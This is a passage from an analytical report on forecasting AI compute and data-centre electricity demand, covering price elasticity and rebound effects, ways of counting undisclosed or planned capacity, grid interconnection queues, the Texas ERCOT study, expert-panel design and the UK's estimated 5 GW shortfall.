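| 0.4 | × 0.2 | × 0.9 |
| 0.8 | × 0.6 | × 2.6 |
| 1.0 | × 1.0 | × 4.3 |
| 1.2 | × 1.7 | × 7.2 |

In the last column, compute use grows whenever the elasticity is above about 0.43. A forecaster who applies the usual threshold of 1 to token prices could therefore predict falling demand for chips when demand is rising. The largest multipliers can't continue for long, because nobody can build seven times as many chips every year. Chips would become scarce, and the price would stop falling so quickly.

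A constant elasticity is also implausible over such large changes. If prices fell thirteenfold a year for four years, the total fall would be 28,561-fold, and nobody has seen how customers respond to a fall that large. If prices fell 4.7-fold a year, the slower rate that Roodman and Bye found for older abilities, the gap between the two four-year paths would be about 12-fold instead of 60-fold.

Elasticity also differs between customers. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) divides demand into four groups, ranging from independent developers, who respond strongly to price, to real-time uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where demand hardly changes with price. The ranking is sensible, but the paper gives no estimates to support it. If it is right, the elasticity of the whole market will fall as AI becomes part of essential products.

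Finally, many customers move to the best model and give it harder work instead of running the same tasks on this year's cheap model. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of running the most advanced models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Deloitte cites an Nvidia estimate that a request requiring long reasoning uses more than 100 times the compute of a simple one. In the simple model, new uses like these appear as growth in A, which is independent of the elasticity.

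### The flat decade and the growth that followed

The best evidence that efficiency can hold down electricity use comes from the 2010s. The 2020 study by Masanet and colleagues found that data centres did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. Workloads grew 26% a year, but electricity per unit of computing fell about sixfold over the period, or 20% a year, which almost offset that growth.

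Part of that gain came from better cooling and from the move to cloud data centres, which companies could make only once. Cutting PUE from 2.0 to 1.2 saves 40% of the electricity, but cutting it from 1.2 to 1.1 saves only 8%. AI data centres are already efficient, so they have less to gain this way.

Data-centre electricity consumption began to accelerate around 2017, both worldwide and in the United States, five years before ChatGPT, according to an IEA finding that Fan and colleagues quote. It kept growing after 2022 even as chips improved. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data centres' electrical power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. Better hardware accounts for the difference, and without it OpenAI would have needed even more electricity for the same computing.

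Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of chips sold across the industry each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If new chips also do 40% more work per watt each year, the electrical power needed to run them grows about 1.8-fold a year.

### The reaction to DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total consumption, and predicted that use of AI would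 soar.

Within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon announced higher capital spending for 2025, and by spring 2026 chips were scarce. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that the rental price of an H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen about 30% since November. It also reported that the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, each week had quadrupled between January and March. In Broadband Breakfast's report on the shortage, Galabov of Omdia said the argument that efficient models reduce compute needs was not holding up.

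Nadella was right about the direction, but the episode doesn't show that the elasticity is above 1. Companies began using AI agents widely over the same months, and a single agent request can trigger hundreds of model calls. Some of that demand exists because models became cheap enough to call that often, and some because they became good enough to be worth calling. Both causes make chips scarce and push up rents, so rents can't be used to separate them.

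### Estimates of the elasticity

There are few direct estimates of how much AI use rises when prices fall, and they conflict. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a model with a 10% lower price had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which implies an elasticity of about 0.06. But expensive models are usually better, and companies with critical tasks pay for them, so comparing models of different quality hides much of the effect of price. The study also reports that making some models very cheap led people to use them for far more tasks and to consume more tokens in total.

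In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated a short-run price elasticity just above 1, and judged that this left limited scope for the Jevons paradox. With an elasticity so close to 1, a small error would reverse whether the simple model predicts that efficiency gains raise or lower the capacity needed. Such estimates can be too high because a model that cuts its price takes customers from rivals, which adds nothing to total demand. They can also miss long-run growth in demand, since over several years customers build products that they would never have considered at the old price.

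Calculating the elasticity from total growth probably overestimates it, because AI also became more capable in 2025 and people would have used more of it even at the old price. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. If a 13-fold fall in prices caused all of this growth, the elasticity was 1.4 assuming computation per task also fell 13-fold, or 0.86 assuming it fell threefold.

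Growth in compute spending is similarly ambiguous evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the elasticity were below 1 and nothing else changed, spending would fall as AI got cheaper. But much else is certainly changing, so the growth in spending doesn't show that the elasticity is above 1.

A planner can use this evidence without knowing the elasticity. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. Chips could keep up only if the computation per token fell about threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* found roughly that rate for algorithms, but it assumes constant quality, and customers who move to larger models or longer tasks use up some of the gain. Epoch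 AI calls its demand figures highly uncertain, partly because it doesn't know the size of the models behind them.

### Counting the same gain twice

An expert panel can produce a wrong forecast from sensible answers if the facilitator counts efficiency gains twice. Suppose an expert expects the number of AI tasks to grow 100-fold by 2030 and the IT load per task to fall 25-fold. The expert therefore forecasts that the capacity AI needs will rise from 30 GW to 120 GW. When asked separately how much more efficient AI will become, the expert answers 25-fold. A facilitator who thinks the 120 GW excludes efficiency gains will divide it by 25 and report less than 5 GW.

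The facilitator can also omit the rebound in demand. An expert who assumes today's prices might say that tasks will grow eightfold. Dividing by 25 for efficiency then gives about 10 GW, but the same expert would have forecast far more tasks if told that they would become cheaper. LEAP's survey on AI's share of US electricity avoided both errors by asking only for the total. However, readers can't tell how much efficiency each expert assumed, and the panellists' comments show that they disagreed about whether efficiency would reduce consumption at all.

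Scenarios usually leave out the rebound in demand. For instance, the IEA's High Efficiency case has the same demand for services as its Base Case, which implies an elasticity of zero. EPRI's 2026 scenarios, which vary how many projects developers complete, have the opposite problem. EPRI says that efficiency gains may not fully offset demand in the near term, but none of its three scenarios shows what would happen if they did.

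Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, varied efficiency, price elasticity and income elasticity (the response of demand to economic growth) in one model of the US energy system. Raising the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed electricity use by at most 5%, and they concluded that price has little influence. But they held efficiency fixed in those runs, so the price of AI computing probably changed too little for the elasticity to have much effect.

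Their fast-efficiency scenario produced electricity use so low that they called it implausible. It assumed that performance per unit of energy would double every 2.34 years, or rise 34% a year, which is slower than the 40% that Epoch AI measured. The assumed growth in computing is more likely the implausible part. In the baseline, AI's electricity use grows from about 420 TWh in 2030 to 830 TWh in 2050, which means that AI computing grows only 3.5% a year if efficiency is fixed. Combining realistic efficiency gains with such slow growth in use will always make electricity demand collapse.

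### Asking about efficiency first

A panel can avoid these errors by forecasting efficiency first and then forecasting use at several stated levels of efficiency. The first question has to define a task and a quality level, such as fixing a given share of a published set of software bugs, and name the organisation that will measure the electricity used. The number of agents per megawatt from Artificial Analysis is a possible starting point, but it keeps the AI model fixed, so it would miss the gains from better models. Each expert gives low, median and high estimates of how much IT load per task will fall by the end of 2030.

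The facilitator then chooses three levels from the panel's range and asks every expert about each of them. One question might read: "Suppose that IT load per task has fallen 50-fold by the end of 2030. If an hour on a GPU cost the same as today, how many times as many tasks as in 2026 would customers want to run?" The question specifies the hourly GPU price because some experts would otherwise forecast how much AI customers will be able to use, which depends on how many data centres exist by then.

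In this invented example, AI starts at 30 GW and one expert has answered every question.

| Fall in IT load per task | Probability | Growth in tasks (median) | IT load (median) | Chance of more than 150 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 30% | 50-fold | 150 GW | 50% |
| 50-fold | 50% | 180-fold | 108 GW | 25% |
| 250-fold | 20% | 650-fold | 78 GW | 10% |

The 250-fold row roughly corresponds to four years of fourfold annual gains. Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives an overall chance of about 30% that demand will exceed 150 GW (0.3 × 50% + 0.5 × 25% + 0.2 × 10%).

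The answers also imply an elasticity of 0.8, because each fivefold gain in efficiency raises the number of tasks about 3.6-fold. Extending the same pattern to no efficiency gain gives about eight times as many tasks as today. This expert therefore thinks that efficiency gains reduce the capacity needed, from 150 GW to 78 GW across the table, but that demand will still at least double in every row. The simple model with the same elasticity predicted a collapse because it left out the eightfold growth in tasks expected even without efficiency gains.

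Before the second round, the facilitator should show each expert the gigawatts their answers imply. Someone who gives 650-fold without much thought may reconsider after seeing the total. The panel can then discuss whether its members disagree about technology or about customers, which a single question about gigawatts would not reveal.

The conditional answers are predictions and don't isolate the effect of efficiency. If IT load per task falls 250-fold, AI research has probably gone well in general, so models are also more capable and in greater demand. A grid planner needs this combined prediction, but a government considering a subsidy for efficient chips needs to ask separately what the subsidy alone would change.

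Only one level of efficiency will occur, so the panel can score just the answers for that level. If the measured fall is 40-fold, the 50-fold answers are the closest available test, and the facilitator should agree in advance how to interpolate between the rows.

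## How can forecasters count capacity that is not disclosed or may never be built?

To forecast capacity in 2030, forecasters need to count what is running now and judge which planned data centres will open. They can overestimate a shortage by missing capacity that owners are building or running but have not reported. They can also underestimate a shortage, or fail to expect one, by counting announced projects that nobody will finish.

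Missing unreported capacity and overestimating how much announced capacity will be built can also offset each other, which makes both mistakes harder to notice. Suppose a region has 10 GW running, of which 3 GW is unreported, and by 2030 developers will finish 8 GW of the 20 GW they have announced. The true total for 2030 is 18 GW. A forecaster who adds all the announcements to the 7 GW of known capacity gets 27 GW. Another, who assumes that developers will finish 55% of what they announce, gets the correct 18 GW, even though the starting figure is 30% too low and the completion rate should be 40%.

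### Chip sales

Every AI data centre needs chips, and only a few companies design them, so chip sales are a good starting point for finding unreported capacity. The companies seldom publish how many they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For AMD, Epoch AI starts from revenue. AMD's data-centre division took in $4.34 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes 35% to 50% of that to AI chips, or about $1.5 to $2.3 billion. AMD's newest AI chip cost roughly $22,000 to $25,000. If AMD had sold only that chip, it would have shipped between 60,000 and 105,000. It also sold older models, so the full calculation needs an estimate of the mix.

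Amazon is harder to track because it rents out its Trainium chips instead of selling them. You et al. started from two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, which together hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon's rental revenue from Trainium2 rose 150% in one quarter around the time the campuses came online, which suggests that they held more than half of the chips Amazon was renting out. You et al. estimate a total of 2.5 million chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Epoch AI is least confident in its Trainium figures and most confident in those for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

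Sales data don't show where chips went or whether they are running. Epoch AI assumes that chips are installed about three months after they are sold. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate about a quarter of all compute ever sold was sold in the last three months. A forecaster who counts every chip sold as running would overstate working capacity by about a third.

### Satellite images and permits

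Satellite images can show where the chips are. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a large AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having rows of cooling equipment, a line of backup generators and a substation. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of the IT load:

IT load = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

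The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which their model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, equivalent to about 212 MW.

Permits are a useful check because developers usually need one for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI made six estimates from different kinds of evidence, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. The group thinks that 80% of its IT load estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. The cooling model gave 1.5 GW for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the researchers had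 mistaken one type of cooling unit for another.

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that Epoch AI's hub began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that coverage was 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Roughly 20% to 70% of the world's AI compute is at sites that are not on Epoch AI's list. The undisclosed share is smaller, because some of those sites are publicly known but too small or too old to be a priority. The 96 sites on the list now have 15.1 GW of IT load, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads. Dividing 15.1 GW by the share of world compute that the list covers gives about 33 GW of AI compute worldwide, with a range of 19 to 50 GW. The true figure is probably above 33 GW, because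 coverage is measured in computing speed and the older chips missing from the list need more power for the same speed.

The IEA's satellite tracking found 17 GW at 93 large AI sites, which is within 15% of Epoch AI's total whether the IEA counts IT load or total power. The agreement suggests that both groups measure large sites reasonably well. It is weaker evidence that they have found every large site, since both look for the same kinds of equipment and probably follow the same news.

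Satellite images miss some kinds of capacity. Data centres below 100 MW attract little attention, and together they could hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of chips. Images also don't show who is using the chips, and AI companies often keep their rental agreements secret. They can't show a project before anyone has cleared the land, either. Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has begun, so its list reaches two or three years ahead at most.

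Public planners also have less information than some private buyers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis has a satellite-based model too, but sells it to companies.

### Company reports and spending

Listed companies report their spending and some report their electricity use, but the figures arrive late and combine AI with other activities. Spencer and Singh (2026) estimate in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's update of its 2025 report, that Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta used 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than in 2023. In spring 2026 the companies had not yet published figures for 2025. The IEA had to infer Amazon's electricity use from its water demand.

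Spending is more up to date and gives a rough ceiling on construction. Epoch AI assumes that 1 GW of IT load costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. The IEA's figure for advanced AI sites is $40 to $50 billion. At those prices, the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend in 2026 would buy 14 to 19 GW. The real addition is probably smaller, because the total includes warehouses, ordinary servers and payments for sites that will open later. But the total leaves out most of the capacity the four companies rent, which other firms pay to build.

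### China

Chinese capacity is the hardest to count. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then tracked were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of what researchers can verify from open sources. Official announcements are an uncertain guide to how much will be built. According to Spencer and Singh, China registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs in 2025, but senior officials have warned against overinvestment, and developers have cancelled many projects.

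Satellite images can still show when data centres open in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to date the opening of each building at Huawei's AI campus in Inner Mongolia. The researchers judged that one building was running in June 2025 because it was structurally complete and some cooling fans left coloured smears in the image, a sign that they were turning. In March 2026 another building still had a crane over it and no water vapour rising from its cooling towers, so they did not count it as open until May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

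By August 2026, Horinger, in China, had an estimated 170 MW of IT load and computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the most powerful AI data centre known, has 946 MW and the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 uses 0.85, so a gigawatt at Horinger provides about 40% as much computing. If Horinger is typical of Chinese data centres, comparing China with the United States in gigawatts would overstate China's compute.

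Estimates of Huawei's chip output differ widely. For 2025, You and colleagues use 800,000 chips, equal to about 530,000 H100s, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

Chinese buyers also obtain smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is almost as much as Huawei produced in 2024 and 2025 combined, and at the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. Nvidia's sales figures already include these chips, so smuggling hardly affects the world total but makes estimates for individual countries wrong. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot learn how China uses compute without something like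 a requirement to identify customers.

### Requests for grid connections

Forecasters looking beyond sites already under construction often use interconnection requests, which are developers' applications to connect to the grid. These greatly overstate what developers will build. Demand on the grid that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs for most of the state has never exceeded 85 GW. Spencer and Singh report that ERCOT's queue of large new customers grew from 63 GW in December 2024, when about three-quarters of it was data centres, to over 230 GW in January 2026. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

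Developers often file requests for the same project with several utilities, which usually can't compare them. In London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a former Texas utility commissioner explains that when a place in the queue costs less than going without one, "you'll buy queue positions all day long". If a developer asks three utilities for 300 MW each but will build only once, each utility should count 100 MW. A utility that doesn't know about the other two requests may count all 300 MW.

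Most estimates of completion rates are informal. London Economics International quotes a former Google software director who said there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres being built, which implies a completion rate of 10% to 20%. The president of a shale gas company expected developers to build 10% of announced projects, and neither figure comes with supporting data.

The evidence from Ohio is firmer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that AEP Ohio's queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility placed additional requirements on applicants in 2025. That is a 57% drop, and the remaining 43% is an upper limit on the original queue's completion rate, since some of those projects will fail too.

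Queues also miss data centres that generate their own electricity. Spencer and Singh think on-site gas generators could supply 15 to 27 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States. But satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of these projects, which the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes to technical and financial hurdles.

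### The Texas study

The most thorough public attempt to find out which projects are real covers Texas. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, hired the consultancy DNV, which finished its forecast in February 2026. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, describes the work. The forecasters started with a commercial database from the firm Baxtel, which listed 407 running and planned sites in ERCOT's region in July 2025. Planned capacity there had more than tripled in a year, from 9.3 to 29.3 GW. ERCOT also gave them a log of 244 interconnection requests.

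Rosenberg and colleagues could not investigate every project, so they checked 41 of the Baxtel sites and 40 of the requests. The Baxtel sample was about a tenth of the sites, but they report that it covered 55% of the capacity, because they chose it to include many of the largest projects. For each sampled project, they looked at local news, building permits, satellite images and regulators' records, and interviewed developers. They judged whether the project would be completed, when it would start, how large it would be and whether it would open in phases.

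Next they extended the results to all the Baxtel listings, treating cloud companies' own sites, rented sites and cryptocurrency mines separately. They did not extend the results for the requests, because they concluded that their sample already contained most of the viable projects. The table gives the resulting forecasts of capacity in gigawatts, including cooling and cryptocurrency mining.

| Case | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
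|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: openings slip by one or two years, with some allowance for failure | 10.2 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Base: consistent rules for start dates | 10.2 | 14.7 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 44.8 |
| High: openings come a year earlier where possible | 10.2 | 30.7 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

(The paper's summary gives 39.4 GW for the high case in 2027.) The three cases differ by a factor of two in 2027 but almost agree by 2030. They mostly vary when projects open, and the low case's allowance for failed projects has almost disappeared by 2030. The base case adds about 35 GW in five years, more than the 29.3 GW that Baxtel had listed as planned. The researchers evidently expected developers to build nearly all the projects that passed their checks, and had done most of the discounting earlier, when they set aside requests they couldn't confirm. A planner worried about mass cancellations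 would need a lower case than any of these.

The base case also adds 21 GW in 2027, more than the 13.1 GW the whole United States added in the year to July 2025. According to Spencer and Singh, the supply of memory chips limits production of AI servers to about 25 GW a year worldwide through 2027. With a PUE of 1.3, Texas would need 16 GW of computers to fill its new buildings, nearly two-thirds of that limit. The buildings may open half empty, but the low case looks more realistic for working compute. The high case's 20 GW of new capacity in 2026 is implausible because the 96 sites in Epoch AI's data total only 19.6 GW worldwide.

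For later years, Rosenberg and colleagues took national growth from published forecasts and estimated each county's share. Population, electricity prices, fibre-optic cables and the capacity already running or planned in a county helped to predict its share. Tax breaks did not, probably because earlier data centres had already been built where taxes were low. This model gives 42 GW in 2030 and 48 GW in 2035. The 2030 figure is somewhat inconsistent with the count of existing projects, which is higher, at 44.8 GW, even though it leaves out anything proposed after 2025.

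Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one year of change to learn from, and that the year was extraordinary. They could not check projects in other states as carefully as those in Texas, so duplicates outside Texas may have distorted each county's share. They also had to rely on other organisations' national forecasts, some of which include little detail about their methods.

### How much of a connection does a data centre use?

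ERCOT also gave the researchers the metered electricity use of 54 data centres, which outsiders almost never see. Half of the sites began computing within three months of getting power, but a tenth of the cloud companies' sites took almost three years or longer. On average, daily peak use was about 20% of the approved connection for the first 1,000 days and rose to about 30% after five and a half years. After two years, the highest peak each site had reached averaged 40% to 50% of its approved connection.

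This greatly affects how much power the grid must supply. In the base case, data centres draw 14.1 GW in 2035 during the hours when demand on the whole grid is highest, or 29% of their 48 GW of capacity. They use 107 TWh that year, up from 25 TWh in 2025. In the high case, the 2035 figures are 17.4 GW and 129 TWh. ERCOT's own April 2025 forecast put data centres' maximum load at 37.9 GW by 2030, though that figure sums each site's own peak, whenever it occurs.

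The 20% figure is a poor guide to new AI data centres. Only six of the 54 sites were AI centres, while 28 were cloud centres and 13 were cryptocurrency mines. The averages come from sites with at least four and a half years of data, which must have opened by early 2021, before the AI boom. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres consume 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 20% is a share of the connection a developer requested, which may be much larger than the equipment installed so far. But if a new AI campus soon installs enough equipment to match its connection, its demand would be three or four times what a utility planning for 20% expected. Applied to the base case's 35.8 GW in 2027, 20% gives 7 GW of demand and 70% gives 25 GW.

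### Are utilities' forecasts too high?

In a July 2025 report commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, London Economics International argued that nearly every source of error in utilities' data-centre forecasts pushes them up. Developers submit duplicate requests for power, and because most requests come before any contract, they risk little by making them. Many American utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have little reason to doubt a customer whose request would require a new power station. If the customer never arrives, other households and businesses pay much of the cost.

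The consultancy also tested the forecasts against chip supply. It added up the forecasts for regions with 77% of US electricity demand and found 57 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030. At 1,500 to 1,750 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that growth would need about 5.8 million AI chips a year. The consultancy assumed that world production would grow 10.7% a year, from 3.85 million chips in 2023 to 7.9 million in 2030, enough for 63 GW of data centres over the six years. The forecast growth would therefore need 90% of the world's new chips, although the US buys less than half.

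No utility appears to have responded directly to the report, but later evidence has overturned its chip calculation. The 63 GW limit equals 10.5 GW a year, including cooling. Spencer and Singh's memory limit of 25 GW of AI servers a year is about 30 GW with cooling, at the consultancy's assumed PUE of 1.2. The American forecasts would use about a third of that 30 GW, or two-fifths if the regions without forecasts grew as quickly. The consultancy based its calculation on sales by Nvidia, AMD and Intel, leaving out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI found that shipments of Google's chips doubled in one quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

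The argument about incentives is stronger, and AEP Ohio's shrinking queue supports it. But inflated requests do not always produce inflated forecasts, because utilities discount them. Rosenberg and colleagues checked projects one by one, and their base forecast of data centres' peak demand stayed close to ERCOT's until 2027, after which ERCOT's rose much faster. ERCOT had relied on the log of requests, which included many large projects with start dates between 2027 and 2032 and no verifiable details. It had discounted them using the record of projects that started between 2022 and 2024, but projects planned further ahead have more time to fail. The upward bias therefore seems to affect mainly forecasts more than two or three years ahead.

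London Economics International found that some utilities now share risk with large customers by requiring them to pay for at least 50% to 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. These commitments last from one year to 30 years, though the 30-year term is only proposed. The contracts also improve forecasts because they give the developers who sign them a reason to be honest about their plans.

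### What experts can add

People who sign leases or order transformers know about projects that are not yet visible in satellite images, but many of them have signed confidentiality agreements. The anonymity of a Delphi study does not release them from these, and the facilitator still knows who they are. A precise answer can also identify its source. If an anonymous panellist expects 3 GW to open in a rural county where only one company has bought land, others can guess where the panellist works.

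Facilitators can avoid this by asking only about totals too broad to expose any one project, such as capacity across a whole country. An employee could then take a secret project into account without mentioning it, though some employers would object to that. Alternatively, a neutral body could collect each company's figure and publish only the total, as statistical offices do with business surveys. At least three companies would have to take part, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

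Panellists often have an interest in the answer. A developer looking for investors wants its project to seem certain, and a chip company benefits if buyers fear a shortage. A utility may earn more from a high forecast, and a group that opposes new power stations prefers a low one. Weighting panellists equally does not remove the bias if the panel has five developers and one critic. A facilitator should ask panellists to declare their interests and then publish the median for each group. If utilities expect developers to complete 60% of projects and consumer groups expect 20%, a combined figure of 40% would hide their disagreement, which is the most important result.

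Experts are probably most useful for estimating completion rates at each stage of a project. In an invented example, developers have asked for 100 GW in one region.

| Stage at the end of 2026 | Requested | Share running by the end of 2030 (panel median) | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings visible in satellite images | 10 GW | 90% | 9 GW |
| Connection contract signed and deposit paid | 15 GW | 60% | 9 GW |
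| Land and permits only | 25 GW | 20% | 5 GW |
| Request only | 50 GW | 4% | 2 GW |

The expected total is 25 GW. Half of the requested capacity contributes only 2 GW, so the panel shouldn't spend long on it. Projects with contracts deserve the most attention because expert estimates of 40% and 80% for that row would change its contribution from 6 to 12 GW.

The question to experts should ask how many gigawatts will be running, because large campuses open in phases and a project can be "complete" with one building out of eight. It should also specify whether a half-empty building counts in full. Otherwise, an expert may lower the estimate to allow for empty space, and a facilitator who then applies the metered 20% will count the same effect twice.

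Projects also tend to fail together. Suppose the 15 GW with contracts consists of 75 projects of 200 MW, each with a 60% chance of being built. The expected total is 9 GW, and if the projects were independent, the typical error would be about 0.9 GW. But if each project's chance is 80% when investors are willing to lend and 40% when they are not, and the two conditions are equally likely, the typical error is about 3 GW. The facilitator should therefore ask for completion rates under both financing conditions, and for the probability of each condition.

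Physical evidence can limit the effect of secrecy and self-interest. The panel does not need to guess how much of the capacity in the first row exists, and engineers can help interpret the images without revealing anything confidential. For example, someone who installs cooling systems might have spotted the mistake about the Microsoft building in Wisconsin.

Satellite images can also provide test questions for Cooke's method of weighting experts. The facilitator could pick 20 sites where developers had just cleared land and ask each expert how many will have working cooling fans in 18 months. Experts with a commercial interest would lose influence if their optimism proved wrong. Questions about hidden capacity can also be scored, though less easily. A panel could estimate how much AI compute was running on 31 December 2026 at sites missing from Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI dates the buildings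 it finds from old images, so each site it discovers in 2027 or 2028 would add to the known total. An expert's estimate would be too low if the total passed it. A total below the estimate wouldn't prove the estimate too high, because some sites may never be found.

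## How is a shortfall estimated, and how far does it depend on the assumptions?

Forecasters estimate a compute shortfall by projecting demand and capacity separately and subtracting one from the other. The difference between two uncertain numbers is much less certain than either number. The British government's estimate that the country could be 5 GW short by 2030 is a good example because DSIT (2025) published much of the method in an annex to the Compute Roadmap, its plan for computing infrastructure. McKinsey built the model. DSIT calls the projections preliminary and says they are not an agreed government forecast.

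### From spending to gigawatts

McKinsey projected each kind of demand to 2030 in its own way and added the results.

| Part of demand | Method |
|---|---|
| Businesses running generative AI (systems that produce text or images) | Spending in each industry, based on adoption rates and how much compute each use needs, divided by operating cost per watt |
| Consumers | Daily exchanges with a chatbot per connected person × compute per exchange |
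| Training | Known training costs of companies such as OpenAI, extended at past growth rates, divided by operating cost per watt |
| Other AI computing | Demand for AI servers, based on forecasts of Nvidia's chip shipments, minus the generative AI already counted |
| Public services | Much the same method as for businesses |
| Ordinary computing | Worldwide shipments of ordinary processors |

The total rises from 1.8 GW of IT load in 2024 to 5.1 GW in 2030 in the low scenario, 6.3 GW in the medium and 8.5 GW in the high. DSIT expects ordinary computing to grow 6% a year, which would bring it to about 1.8 GW in 2030. AI therefore accounts for about 4.5 GW of the 2030 total in the medium scenario.

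The cost per watt has a large effect on the business and training figures. The annex doesn't give the value behind them, but elsewhere it puts the yearly cost of running an AI data centre at £9.50 a watt in London and £8.40 in Virginia. If British companies spend £10 billion on running AI in 2030, that pays for 1.05 GW at the London cost or 1.19 GW at the Virginia cost. At the B200 rents of early December 2026, a gigawatt would cost about $23 billion a year, or nearly £18 billion at $1.30 to the pound, and the same budget would pay for less than 0.6 GW. Dividing a fixed budget by a cost also assumes a price elasticity of exactly 1, which the evidence on the rebound effect neither confirms nor rules out.

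The consumer figure is the product of three uncertain numbers (users, exchanges per user and energy per exchange), so doubling any of them doubles the result. Suppose 60 million people each have 20 long exchanges a day, and each exchange uses 2.5 watt-hours, an estimate that DSIT quotes from Epoch AI for a query with 10,000 tokens of input. They would use 3 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of 0.125 GW. If the chips were busy only 20% of the time, because operators have to provide for the busiest hours, the service would need about 0.6 GW.

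DSIT says that the compute needed per token could grow by up to 1.3 times a year as models become more complex. Growth at that rate would multiply consumer demand by 4.8 over six years. *The Price of Progress* estimated a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, which would instead reduce the compute needed per token. McKinsey's assumption is reasonable if people always move to the newest models, but a forecaster who expected compute per token to stay level would project only a fifth as much consumer demand.

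McKinsey's demand estimate for other AI computing has a different weakness, because it is based on forecast chip shipments, which already take into account how many chips the factories can make. The demand figure is therefore partly a supply forecast.

### Announced projects and Britain's share of world investment

For supply, McKinsey started with a commercial database of data centres that developers were expanding or had announced, and estimated when each would open. To allow for unannounced projects, it estimated how much of the five largest cloud companies' worldwide investment would go to Britain, and converted the money into gigawatts. It then adjusted the total for abandoned projects, delays in connecting to the grid and planned growth in electricity supply.

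Of these inputs, Britain's share of investment probably affects the estimate most. DSIT says that Britain has received about 9% of the large cloud companies' spending on data centres and expects this to fall to 5% by 2030, perhaps because of high power and construction costs, long lead times and a lack of land. DSIT also says that Britain's share of world data-centre capacity could fall from 3% to 1.5%. With British capacity of 1.8 GW in 2024 and 3.3 GW in 2030, those shares imply that world capacity will grow from 60 to 220 GW and that Britain will get only about 1% of the increase.

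The two sets of percentages are hard to reconcile. If the five companies accounted for half of the world's construction, 5% of their spending would give Britain at least 2.5% of the new capacity, or 4 GW instead of the projected 1.5 GW. Each extra percentage point in Britain's share of the world's growth would add 1.6 GW, more than all the growth in the projection.

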